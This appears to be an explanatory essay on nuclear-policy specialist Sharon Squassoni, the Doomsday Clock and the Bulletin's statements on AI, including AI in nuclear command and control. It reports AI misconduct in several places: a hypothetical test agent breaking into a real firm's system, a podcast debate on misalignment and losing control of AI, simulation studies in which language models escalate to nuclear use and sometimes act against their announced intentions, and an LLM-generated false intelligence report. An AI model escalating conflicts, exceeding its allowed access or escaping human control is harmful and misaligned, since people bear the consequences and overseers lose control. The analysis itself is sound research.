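# Sharon Squassoni on AI, nuclear risk and the Doomsday Clock

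## Squassoni's career and part in setting the Doomsday Clock

Sharon Squassoni is a specialist in nuclear weapons policy and a research professor at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. In 2014 she joined the Science and Security Board, the panel that sets the Doomsday Clock. The Clock is symbolic, and the closer it is set to midnight, the closer experts judge humanity to be to a man-made global catastrophe. It belongs to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (the Bulletin), a non-profit publisher that scientists from the wartime atomic bomb project helped to found in 1945. The board announces a setting every January and explains it in a written statement. Squassoni co-chaired the board when it made its January 2022 and January 2023 announcements.

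The board's statements discuss artificial intelligence (AI) as one danger among several, but Squassoni's own long public record is almost entirely about other subjects. The list of books, reports, articles, testimony and lectures on the Elliott School of International Affairs' page *Sharon Squassoni* runs from 1986 to about 2025 and has no title on AI. The closest entries are seminars on disinformation about weapons of mass destruction, held in Manila, Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur in 2023 and 2024. Titles are limited evidence, since a speaker can discuss AI in a lecture on North Korea without naming it in the title.

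### A career in nuclear policy

Most of that record concerns nonproliferation (the effort to stop more states or groups from obtaining nuclear weapons) and arms control (agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with ways to check compliance). AI bears most directly on a related subject, nuclear command and control, which covers the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds a nuclear strike. The university page does not list command and control among Squassoni's specialities.

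Squassoni began her career in government, working in the 1990s and 2000s at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (a US agency that no longer exists), the State Department and the Congressional Research Service, which prepares research for members of Congress. The Pulitzer Center's profile *Sharon Squassoni* describes her as a former nuclear negotiator for the US government. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2020), a science advocacy group, she was then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace from 2007 through 2009 and ran the Proliferation Prevention Program at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) from 2010 through 2017. She moved to George Washington University in January 2018.

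According to the same announcement, the Union of Concerned Scientists had hired Squassoni to direct its Global Security Program from 1 June 2020, a post that the university page leaves out. She held it for less than two years. A December statement on the news site Common Dreams (2021) names Stephen Young as the programme's acting director, and by January 2022 the Bulletin was again describing Squassoni as a research professor at George Washington.

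Between 2008 and 2019, Squassoni testified to Congress six times, on topics including civil nuclear trade with China and Saudi Arabia. Her current research covers North Korea, the risks of new nuclear energy, and the overlap between climate change and national security. She has also written for people outside the field, including two articles on nuclear weapons for *Teen Vogue* in 2017. On the university page, she describes a "mission" to make such topics understandable to everyone, which is close to the purpose of the Clock.

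### How the board sets the Clock

The Clock first appeared in 1947, at seven minutes to midnight. It stood furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, after the Soviet Union and the United States signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. Climate change became part of the assessment in 2007.

The present board dates from 2008, when a vote split the Bulletin's old Board of Directors into a Governing Board and the Science and Security Board. According to the Bulletin's page *Science and Security Board*, members also advise the magazine's editors and speak to the press. The Bulletin's January 2020 statement, *It is 100 seconds to midnight*, lists Squassoni as one of nineteen members. They include physicists, climate scientists, several nuclear policy specialists, a retired air force general, a *New Yorker* journalist and Jerry Brown, the former governor of California. Herb Lin, who works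 on cybersecurity, was the member whose field was closest to AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies AI, is on the January 2026 list but not the January 2025 list. Squassoni had already left by January 2025.

Squassoni described the procedure to a university reporter, Erickson (2022), in *Doomsday Clock Reveals Time Is Ticking to Restore Civilization*. The board meets twice a year, and for the 2020 setting it met in Chicago in November 2019, about two months before the announcement. Members ask whether the world is better off than it was a year earlier, and then where it stands "in the sweep of time". According to the science magazine Eos, the second question is whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than over the 75 years in which the Bulletin has been asking. Because this question is about the level of risk, a year with little change can still produce a grim setting.

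The board then consults the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors, a separate group that included 13 Nobel laureates in 2020 and eight in 2026. The sponsors' influence on the setting is unclear. The yearly statements describe the Clock as set "in consultation with" them, while the 2022 and 2023 press releases use "with the support of". The Bulletin publishes the setting and the statement together in January. In 2020 its president, Rachel Bronson, said that the editor-in-chief, John Mecklin, wrote the statement, putting the board's discussions into words. Readers therefore can't safely credit a sentence in a Clock statement to any one board member, even a co-chair.

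Squassoni told Erickson that the Clock's setting rests on expert judgement, not on an algorithm or measurement. In 2022 the board left the Clock where it was partly because it did not yet know the outcome of things that might have moved it, such as the Biden administration's unfinished review of nuclear weapons policy. Squassoni mentioned the US return to the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization as hopeful signs, along with the speed with which scientists had produced a COVID-19 vaccine. She did not explain how the members get from such considerations to a number of seconds, whether by voting or by talking until they agree.

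The settings and reasons below come from the timeline in the Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). The last column lists what is publicly known about Squassoni's place on the board.

| January | Seconds to midnight | Main reason the board gave | Squassoni's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | Nuclear war and climate change, made worse by information warfare | Member |
| 2021 | 100 | Failure to counter disinformation, heed science and cooperate | On the board; title unconfirmed |
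| 2022 | 100 | Too little cooperation on existential risks | Co-chair |
| 2023 | 90 | War in Ukraine | Co-chair |
| 2024 | 90 | Continuing, unprecedented danger | Unconfirmed |
| 2025 | 89 | A world already close to the precipice | Not on the list |
| 2026 | 85 | Aggressive great powers and a failure of leadership | Not on the list |

### Dates of board service

Squassoni was a member for at least eight years. Erickson gives 2014 as the starting date. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *3 Minutes to Midnight* (2016) records that she spoke on the Bulletin's panel in January 2016 about a setting of three minutes to midnight. In January 2020 she was an ordinary member, and Robert Rosner, an astrophysicist at the University of Chicago, was chair. By 2022 she was co-chair with Daniel Holz, a physicist at the same university.

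Both still held the title on 1 December 2022, when Spinazze (2022), writing for the Bulletin, announced Alexander Glaser and Ambuj Sagar as new members and thanked Rosner, whose term had ended. Both also held it in January 2023. The Bulletin's undated board page lists Holz as sole chair and does not include Squassoni. The page must be later than December 2022, because it lists Glaser and Sagar. Squassoni is also missing from the members listed in the Bulletin's *2025 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2025) and from the 2026 list. The university page describes her as a past member, and a December newsletter from the Bulletin (2025) calls her a "former" member in introducing her article on South Korea's plans for nuclear submarines.

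Squassoni therefore left the board between the January 2023 and January 2025 announcements. It is unclear whether she helped set the Clock in January 2024. She was no longer on the board for the last two settings, so what their statements say about AI can't be attributed to her, even as one member of a group.

### The announcements of 2022 and 2023

On 20 January 2022 the Clock stayed at 100 seconds to midnight for a third year. "Steady is not good news," Squassoni, the co-chair, said, as reported by UChicago News. In the Bulletin's press release, *At doom's doorstep* (2022), she added that the world was "stuck in a perilous moment" and that the good developments of 2021 had failed to offset bad long-term trends. None of the release's thirteen recommendations mentions AI, but one directly concerns nuclear command and control, saying that President Biden should end the US president's sole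 authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Squassoni said more to Erickson a week later. She thought it would be very hard for anyone to decide to scrap nuclear weapons when the United States might soon be spending $60 billion a year on them. She worried at length about politically motivated misinformation, which makes it harder to agree on the facts that policy needs. She considered a massive exchange of all nuclear weapons, which would end civilisation, possible but highly unlikely. She expected a slow march to midnight on the Clock instead, driven mainly by climate and public health crises. She was hopeful about technology, and in a general remark that did not name AI, she called human ingenuity and technological potential "tremendous" and in need of a push in the right direction.

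Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month. On 24 January 2023 the board moved the Clock to 90 seconds to midnight, and Brown, Squassoni and Holz explained the move in an opinion article for CNN. They wrote that Vladimir Putin's threats raised the "terrifying possibility" of the first use of nuclear weapons since 1945, whether by accident, miscalculation or decision. They noted that Ukraine had given up the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal in return for promises that Russia then broke. They also warned that unless the United States and Russia resumed talks, New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between them, would expire in 2026 and mutual inspections would end.

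The article is darker than the interview from a year before, but doesn't contradict it. In the interview, Squassoni called only an exchange of whole arsenals highly unlikely, and the use of a single nuclear weapon in Ukraine is far more likely than that. The article is better evidence of her own views than any Clock statement, because three named people signed it and CNN noted that the opinions were their own. It barely discusses technology. The article says, in one sentence near the end, that threats from "disruptive technologies" grow as science advances. That is the board's heading for AI, cyber operations, disinformation and similar developments, but the article doesn't use the words "artificial intelligence".

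### Whether the Clock measures anything

Gizmodo (2022) called the Clock a 75-year-old "relic" and mocked the 2022 announcement for repeating the same warning for a third year in a row. The mockery reflects a serious complaint that the Clock looks like a measuring instrument and gives readings in seconds, although nothing has been measured.

The Clock's history suggests that a second has no fixed value. The board moved the hand by 20 seconds in 2020, by ten in 2023 and by one in 2025, when it told readers to treat even a single second as a sign of extreme danger. Comparisons across decades are also unreliable. The 1991 setting of 17 minutes came before climate change entered the assessment, so the difference between it and the 100 seconds of 2022 partly reflects a longer list of worries. It is also hard to say what evidence, short of the catastrophe itself, would show that a setting had been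 wrong.

Some people thought the 2020 Doomsday Clock setting was too alarmist. The Bulletin's *Annual Report 2020* replied that the pandemic had made their criticisms look "seriously misplaced", since the statement accompanying the setting had warned about politicians eroding science and international cooperation. The reply gives some support to the statement's reasoning but little to the setting itself, because the report gives nuclear war and climate change as the main reasons for moving the hand.

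Squassoni's answer is more modest and holds up better. She stressed to Erickson that the setting is a metaphor that serves as a warning, not a projection. On this view, the critics are right on their main point, that the Clock is not a gauge, and the public should judge it like any other warning, by whether the reasons are sound and whether anyone acts on them. *Gizmodo*'s other complaint still applies, because people may stop listening to a warning that hardly changes from year to year. The setting also combines nuclear weapons, climate, biology and technology in one number, so nobody can work out from 85 seconds how much of the danger the board attributes to AI.

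## What the Doomsday Clock statements say about artificial intelligence

The board warned about AI in January 2020, almost three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The two statements it issued while Squassoni was co-chair have much less on the subject, with one passage on surveillance in 2022 and nothing in 2023. AI became a leading topic only in January 2024, when she may or may not still have been a member. The 2025 and 2026 statements, which have the most on AI in weapons and biology, came out after she had left.

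### The statements of 2020 to 2023

Squassoni was an ordinary member of the board when it wrote, in the Bulletin's *2020 Doomsday Clock Statement*, that AI was progressing "at a frenzied pace". The board feared weapons that would decide to kill without human supervision. It said armed forces were already using AI in command and control, although research had shown such systems to be vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. It wanted people to keep firm control of nuclear weapons in particular. The board also worried that deepfakes, fabricated recordings that can pass as genuine, could cause misunderstandings or provocations that lead to war.

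AI was still a minor theme. The board named nuclear war and climate change as the two existential dangers (dangers to the survival of civilisation) and said information warfare made both worse. None of its recommendations that year mentioned AI. A year later, the Bulletin's *2021 Doomsday Clock Statement* attributed the setting to institutional decay, science denialism, aggressive nuclear postures and disinformation campaigns, but did not list AI as a reason.

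The Bulletin's *2022 Doomsday Clock Statement*, the first with Squassoni as co-chair, mentions AI once. The board reported that AI and facial recognition systems meant to detect emotions had been tested on Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and that China wanted standards for software that could tell people apart by ethnic group. The board thought the spread of such tools would threaten human rights around the world "and, therefore, civilization as we know and practice it". It also wrote at length about disinformation on the 2020 US election and COVID-19, for which it criticised members of Congress, state leaders and social media companies, but it did not connect any of this with AI.

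The Bulletin's *2023 Doomsday Clock Statement* does not mention AI, even in its section on disruptive technologies. That section covers disinformation, cyberattacks, satellites, combat drones and, again, surveillance in Xinjiang, this time without mentioning AI. Squassoni, Brown and Holz referred to "disruptive technologies" in their CNN article that month, but given what the board had just written under that heading, the phrase can't safely be read as a warning about AI.

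The board did not explain the omission. The reason may be that ChatGPT was less than two months old when the statement came out, and that the statement focused mainly on the war in Ukraine.

### The statements of 2024 to 2026

A year later, in the Bulletin's *2024 Doomsday Clock Statement*, the board called the advance of generative AI (software that produces text, images or other material on request) the year's most significant development in disruptive technology. In the accompanying press release, Starkey (2024) put it among the main threats behind the Clock's setting, along with the war in Ukraine and record heat.

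The board did not take a side on whether further rapid progress in AI could pose an existential risk. It reported that some respected experts thought it could, while others thought this "highly speculative" and a distraction from harms that AI was already causing. The board was fairly hopeful about regulation, and listed a proposed European Union law, an executive order by President Biden, the Bletchley Declaration endorsed by 28 countries, and a declaration on responsible military use of AI supported by 51 states.

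In its January 2025 statement, published by the Bulletin, the board itself now judged it "highly speculative" that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, could be an existential threat by themselves. But it added that the dangers, "existential or otherwise", would increase with each generation of models. Much of the remaining text on AI repeated the previous year's with small changes. In both years the board wrote that the United States planned to deploy thousands of autonomous weapon systems "in the next two years", so the implied deadline moved back a year without explanation.

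The Bulletin's *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* changed tone. Its first paragraph includes the "potential threat" of AI in a list that ends with "other apocalyptic dangers". The statement drops the verdict of "highly speculative" and the word "fortunately", with which the board had opened its remarks on regulation in both previous years. The board instead accused the Trump administration of a "dangerous prioritization of innovation over safety" for revoking an earlier executive order on AI safety. It also reported that the US government and industry lobbyists were pressing the European Union to delay or weaken its AI Act.

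The longer section on technology that the Bulletin published with the 2026 statement is calmer in tone. The board credited AI with contributing to several scientific discoveries, including more accurate predictions of protein structure, and described military planning and logistics as "relatively benign" uses. Lethal autonomous weapons, which identify and destroy targets without human intervention, had been "of particular concern" in 2024 and 2025, but the board no longer singled them out. Most of the new and alarming material in the 2026 passages is about governments dropping restraints, with less about what AI had become able to do.

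### Disinformation, weapons and pathogens

The board's most consistent warning about AI is that it corrupts public information. AI makes it easier to spread false material and harder to detect it. The harm is indirect, because people who can't agree on the facts can't deal with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. In 2024 and 2025 the board wrote that AI's distortion of information "may be" an important factor in such failures, and in 2026 that it "will likely remain" an important obstacle. The Bulletin published its most concrete example in 2026, when it wrote that President Trump had distributed AI-generated videos announcing the "medbed", a supposed medical treatment from a conspiracy theory.

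In all three years the board asked for "appropriate governance" of the technologies concerned without explaining what that would require. It also gave little evidence of AI's share of the problem. In 2025 it cited reports of Chinese and Russian disinformation campaigns against the 2024 US elections, but it did not estimate how much AI had contributed or say whether the campaigns had changed any votes. The board's own account of election lies and vaccine refusal in 2021 shows how much damage disinformation could do before generative AI was in wide use. AI may well make disinformation worse, but the problem would remain without it.

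In 2024 the board broadened its point about surveillance in Xinjiang, writing that AI, combined with sensors, helps authoritarian governments monitor citizens, persecute dissenters and censor what people see. It did not return to the subject in the next two statements.

In 2020 the board feared weapons that choose whom to kill, and warned that highly automated, high-speed warfare could end in global catastrophe. By 2025 it could cite several reports of AI in weapons targeting in Ukraine and an AI-based system that Israel had reportedly used to draw up lists of targets in Gaza. It feared that armed forces would let machines make decisions that "could kill on a vast scale". In 2024 and again in 2025, it recommended that governments first agree on the areas, such as the military or biotechnology, in which rules should apply to AI, and then agree on the rules. In 2026 it asked for talks among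 the United States, Russia and China. The board has not proposed a ban on autonomous weapons in any of the statements that discuss them.

Pathogens are the newest of these worries. In January 2025 the board wrote that advances in AI had raised the risk of terrorists or states designing biological weapons "for which countermeasures do not exist". It added that governments and scientists hesitated to restrict AI in biology because they feared missing important discoveries. None of the five steps the board recommended against biological threats that year mentions AI, so it seems to have shared this hesitation. In 2026 the board asked for international cooperation on "meaningful measures" to make AI-created biological threats less likely, but it did not name any. It also did not mention that someone with a dangerous design still has to make the organism, and that laboratories and suppliers might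 be able to stop them at that stage.

### The launch-button argument

The board's most careful reasoning about AI concerns the control of physical systems. In the 2024 statement, it argued that AI is software, so it can threaten people physically only through a link to devices that change the physical world. It said that connecting "the metaphorical nuclear launch button" to ChatGPT would certainly threaten humanity's existence, but "the existential threat would be from nuclear weapons, not AI". The board therefore saw the danger in bad human decisions to put AI in charge of important physical systems. As a real example of such a link, it mentioned an experiment from December 2023 in which researchers had coupled language models to a laboratory run by robots, which then made new materials.

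The starting point is hard to dispute, and it is useful because it directs attention to the connections that people can refuse to make. The conclusion "not AI" is weaker. If a missile crew is safe with its button until somebody wires the button to a chatbot, the chatbot is at least part of the cause of the danger. Holz himself later treated the question as open in a podcast interview with Liron Shapira from about February 2026. He imagined an AI in command and control that malfunctions and starts a nuclear war, and asked whether nuclear weapons or AI would be to blame. For such cases, he suggested comparing the world with the factor to the world without it, a test he applied to climate change. By that test, both the weapons and the AI are causes of the war, since removing either would prevent it.

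In 2025 the board also widened the argument, saying that AI could pose a physical threat only if it was linked to a device "or to decisions that humans make about that world". The addition was sensible, since a false warning from an AI that persuades a general can do as much harm as an AI connected to a launcher. But almost any use of AI informs some human decision, so the requirement of a link no longer identifies a small set of dangerous connections. By 2026 the board had dropped the whole argument. The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell had joined the board in the meantime, but the Bulletin gave no reason for the cut.

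People can also connect an AI to outside systems by mistake, which is another weakness in the claim that the danger comes from human decisions to put AI in control. Suppose a company tests whether an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, can break into computers. The testers believe they have cut it off from the internet, but one setting is wrong, and the agent breaks into a real firm's system instead of a simulated one.

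The board's premise would still hold in such a case, because the agent could act on the outside world only through a link that people had made. But nobody would have decided to give the agent control of the system it entered. An internet connection is also very different from a launch button, because it leads to a vast number of machines that nobody had in mind when they set it up. A rule against handing AI the controls of dangerous equipment would not prevent this kind of accident. Preventing it would take better isolation of the tests, or agents that stop when the evidence suggests that a target is real.

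A break-in like this would still be far from a catastrophe, which, by the board's argument, would require weapons or other dangerous equipment at the other end of the link.

### AI that escapes human control

Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, told Holz that the board had never explicitly acknowledged the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Shapira fears that a system far more capable than people will do this after they have lost the ability to switch it off. He is right about the statements. None from 2022 to 2026 names loss of control as a danger, though the board did report in 2024 that some experts feared existential risk. The closest phrase is "marginally controlled AI development," from 2020, which could just as well mean weak regulation.

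Holz replied that the board certainly discusses misalignment, and that misalignment is one reason the board calls AI a growing concern. He expected later statements to be more specific. Asked for his own estimate of the chance of uncontrollable, superintelligent AI by 2050, he said about ten or twenty per cent, with large uncertainty. Shapira said about fifty per cent.

Shapira then restated Holz's figure as the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone, and Holz did not correct this. But Holz had said shortly before that he was "fuzzy" about what would happen after people lost control of AI, and would not claim that "we're all doomed". The figure is best read as his rough personal estimate of the chance of losing control. It is not the board's estimate, and he did not offer it as a forecast of extinction.

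Even so, it seems at odds with what the Bulletin has said in public. In February 2024 Rachel Bronson, then its president, said of AI that "we're not yet convinced that it's existential". Shapira objected that nobody needs to be convinced of a danger to take it seriously, and that a ten per cent chance of losing control of AI would be huge news. Holz conceded that the criticism was fair, but argued that the board has to publish a single number, which leaves little room for nuance. He added that the history of the Cold War allows real estimates for nuclear war, while a "cloud of uncertainty" surrounds AI. To set the number, he said, groups of experts write papers on their own fields and present them to the others, with the biologists always giving the most frightening presentation. The members then talk until they reach a consensus, with "no math involved".

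The two men disagreed mainly about which risk should rank higher. Shapira argued that the world has muddled through with nuclear weapons so far, whereas superintelligent AI would allow no second attempt. Holz attributed that record more to luck than skill, and thought the odds of getting through the Cold War had probably been worse than even. Nuclear war could also happen within the hour, without any new inventions. That is a good reason for the statement to put nuclear weapons first, but it doesn't explain why the statement shouldn't name a risk that the chair puts at ten per cent or more.

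Other experts think the risk is far smaller. According to Shapira, the AI researcher Yann LeCun puts the chance of doom below 0.1 per cent, and the economist Tyler Cowen finds no convincing peer-reviewed papers supporting a high near-term risk. Holz agreed that peer review in the field is lacking, and said that students at the laboratory he founded in Chicago had failed to reproduce some published results. Opinions on the board vary widely. A year after it called the threat "highly speculative", its members included the nuclear policy specialist Jon Wolfsthal, who had praised a book arguing that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity.

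The last part of Shapira's scenario, in which an unstoppable AI does whatever it wants with the world, can still fairly be called "speculative." The earlier parts are less so because, as Holz told Shapira, some AI systems already show misalignment. The board could name the risk and call it uncertain in one sentence, much as it did with expert opinion in 2024.

### Squassoni on disinformation

Disinformation is the one subject the board connects with AI on which Squassoni has a record of her own. In the January 2022 interview with Erickson, she worried that misinformation makes it harder to agree on the facts that policy needs. The board raised the same problem in connection with AI two years later, but she was talking about politically motivated misinformation, not misinformation produced by machines. The Hill's *Doomsday clock remains at closest point to midnight* reports that her colleague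 Herb Lin went further in January 2022, saying that political tribes living in separate "factual universes" were in themselves an existential threat to modern civilisation.

Squassoni's later seminars, held by the Honolulu research institute Pacific Forum, dealt with false claims about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The last was for the US State Department. The January 2023 statement, issued when Squassoni co-chaired the board, includes a prominent example of such claims, Russia's false accusation that Ukraine planned to use chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The board feared that Russia might be thinking of using biological weapons itself. The Bulletin noted that Russia's ambassador had told the UN Security Council the story about a hidden bioweapons programme in March 2022.

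An ambassador can spread a story like that by speaking publicly, without AI. Generative AI could produce forged evidence for it, such as a video of a laboratory that does not exist, but it is not known whether anyone at the seminars discussed this. Squassoni has made no known public statement about AI.

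## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

Squassoni has made no known statements on AI, including its use in nuclear command and control. She could have made one on 19 February 2021, when she and fellow board member Herb Lin discussed the Clock on Connecticut Public Radio's *Apocalypse When?*, but the station's summary mentions climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and misinformation, not AI. The argument against relying on AI for this purpose therefore comes from the board, which made it most directly in January 2026, after she had left.

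In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), the board wrote that AI in command and control "may be problematic", especially in decisions to use nuclear weapons. It cited a statement by the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces, that a human would always make the final decision. He had also said that AI might conceivably become part of decision support, the software that sorts information or proposes options for the person deciding. The board warned that even with a human always in the loop, "a too-heavy dependence on black-box systems could present a serious danger".

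A black box is a system whose results people can see but whose workings they can't inspect. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that machine learning produces black boxes because it stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers, which people generally can't turn into understandable rules. The danger differs a good deal between stages of nuclear command, and the board did not say which stages worried it most.

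### From the sensors to the order

Nuclear command and control starts with satellites and radars that look for missile launches. US early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology for this, according to Agahi (2026) in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. In *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, the Federation of American Scientists expects AI to be used first in these sensors and in decision support. AI can recognise patterns faster than a person, which could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025).

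The best-known failure at this stage happened in September 1983, when a Soviet system mistook sunlight passing through clouds for five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, did not believe the warning because five missiles seemed too few for a real attack and he knew the system was new. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) adds that the ground radars had picked up nothing. The Soviet system was not AI in today's sense, but an AI system could make the same kind of mistake in conditions missing from its training data, and people might not be able to explain why.

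AI can also help to find the other side's weapons. Lin cites missile submarines, which deter an attack because they can hide and strike back. If AI made them easy to find, an enemy might be more tempted to destroy them first. Chinese military researchers fear that American AI could make China's missiles easy to find, according to a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*. This danger exists even when the AI works as intended, and it grows as the AI gets better.

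Officers must then judge whether the signals amount to an attack. The United States requires two independent sensing methods, such as satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. AI could help resolve conflicting signals quickly, and an article in the magazine War on the Rocks considers an algorithm that would give leaders strong evidence that an alert was false. But merging data from the two methods can weaken the independence that makes the second check useful. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* describes this problem in China, where the armed forces want to react faster and are trying to merge data from several kinds of sensor.

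In November 1979 a training tape ended up in a working US warning computer and set off a false alarm. Lin thinks an AI that combined all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the tape's data for a real attack, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack would. Someone had to look beyond the sensor data to identify the error. Lin's conclusion holds for an AI that receives only sensor data. An AI that could also check which tapes were running might have done better, but its designers would have had to foresee the mistake.

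If the warning looks real, the leader needs options. AI could help staff prepare plans long before a crisis, for example by working out flight paths for cruise missiles, and people would have time to check the results. Using AI to recommend a course of action during a crisis is much riskier, because it involves guessing an enemy's intentions and there is no right answer to test the advice against.

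False information can also reach the leader from outside the nuclear system. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries about this more than about automated launch, which he considers relatively easy to prohibit (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). He notes that the Air Force alone owns over 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and that many ordinary military networks feed or could feed into them. Leaders might not know that AI had shaped what they were reading.

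Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, though not in nuclear command itself. Lillis and Cohen (2026) report in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that, during the war with Iran, US forces planned to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report claimed it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Biddle (2026) writes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that an analyst at US Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model. Officials discovered the error shortly before the operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*. Biddle's title goes too far, since stopping a ship need not lead to war and people did catch the mistake, though only after the report had circulated across the armed forces.

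The last stage is the order. Lin writes that in every known system the leader's decision passes down a human chain of command, which must deliver a genuine order and block a false one. AI could protect the communications from hackers or help confirm the identity of people with access to weapons, for instance by how they walk. The same tools could shut out an authorised officer at a critical moment or let in an impostor. Shanahan also fears deepfakes of leaders making statements in a crisis.

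The board's 2024 example of a launch button connected to ChatGPT belongs to this stage. Lin calls the similar idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes "a misleading caricature", because nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide. The nearest real system is Perimeter, which the Soviet Union reportedly built in the 1980s. According to Depp and Scharre, if its sensors detect a nuclear attack and no signal comes from senior commanders, it passes launch authority to a relatively junior officer, so a person is still in the loop.

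### Automation bias and shortened decision time

Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, weakens the safeguard of having a person in the loop. In 2003, US Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, with people in the loop both times. Depp and Scharre write that the operators did not fully understand the highly automated system and were not effectively in control. They also doubt that anyone can watch a machine work correctly for hours and then suddenly notice a mistake and take over.

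Lin imagines an extreme case, a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, which technically satisfies a promise of human control, but has no other information with which to judge the advice. Before interviewing 32 experts, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025), a Washington non-profit, raised a similar concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but insufficient if AI and other technologies make the information unreliable.

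Time pressure makes the bias worse. Some states may launch their missiles on warning, before the enemy's warheads arrive, and Shanahan notes that this can leave a leader only minutes to decide. AI could help by finishing the analysis sooner, but only if leaders use the extra time to think. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, the commander of US Strategic Command, told senators that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making". If both sides use AI to act faster, neither gains any time, and each has less chance to discover a mistake.

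Missiles in silos add to the pressure because they are vulnerable to a first strike, which gives leaders a reason to launch them quickly. Lin points out that a country without such missiles would be in less danger from a false warning, though he takes no position on scrapping them. Removing them would reduce the risk from a faulty algorithm even if the algorithm were not fixed.

### An illustrative false-alarm calculation

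Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. As an invented example, suppose that real attacks come once a century on average and that a system reports once a day whether one is under way. The system never misses a real attack, and on days without an attack it is right 999 times in 1,000.

A century has about 36,500 days, so the system would report the one real attack and raise between 36 and 37 false alarms. If p is the daily chance of an attack and f is the chance of a false alarm on a quiet day, the chance that a given alarm is real is

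p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If the prior probability of an attack, p, is 1 in 36,500 and the false-alarm rate, f, is 1 in 1,000, the chance that an alarm is real is about 2.7 per cent. A leader who hears that the system is "99.9 per cent accurate" could easily think there is a 99.9 per cent chance that missiles are coming.

A second system makes alarms much more reliable if its errors are independent of the first's. Two such systems of this quality would both give a false alarm on the same day only once in a million days, and an alarm from both would be real about 96 per cent of the time. But if they share a weakness, perhaps because both were trained on the same data, and the second repeats one in ten of the first's false alarms, an alarm from both would be real only about one time in five.

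In a severe crisis, a leader might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. An alarm from the first system alone would then be about 91 per cent likely to be real, if that estimate was right. A leader who overestimated the enemy's hostility would be far too ready to believe a false alarm. Real warning systems give more detailed reports than a daily yes or no, and officers filter them, but they face the same problem. The most important figure is the estimated chance of an attack, which comes from political judgement and can't be supplied by a more accurate sensor.

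### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. They played 21 games, with a total of 329 turns, against one another and against copies of themselves. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time, and the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

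The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached a given level.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one. A model that seems restrained in a test without a deadline may therefore behave quite differently under time pressure in a crisis.

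These results are alarming, but they come from only 21 games. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from that of the story. The accident rule pushed GPT-5.2 into two of the three all-out wars, though the model had already chosen extreme actions. The models also played heads of state instead of advising them, and there were no human players for comparison. The models' makers have since released newer versions.

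*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, found far less nuclear use. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. Half of the scenarios concerned a crisis or conflict, and in these every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time. The models chose to threaten nuclear use more often, at rates ranging from 8 to 22 per cent. The format may explain much of the difference from Payne's results. Each question stood alone and offered five choices, so no model had to respond to an opponent's growing threats over many turns.

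Inconsistency is the more worrying result for decision support. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A leader who saw only one answer would not know that the model might have given the opposite advice in another run. Consistency would not make the advice safe, however, because Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often.

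Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same fictional crisis and varied only the language. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. The board's argument depends on whether a human leader would follow such advice, which none of these experiments measured.

### The case for limited use

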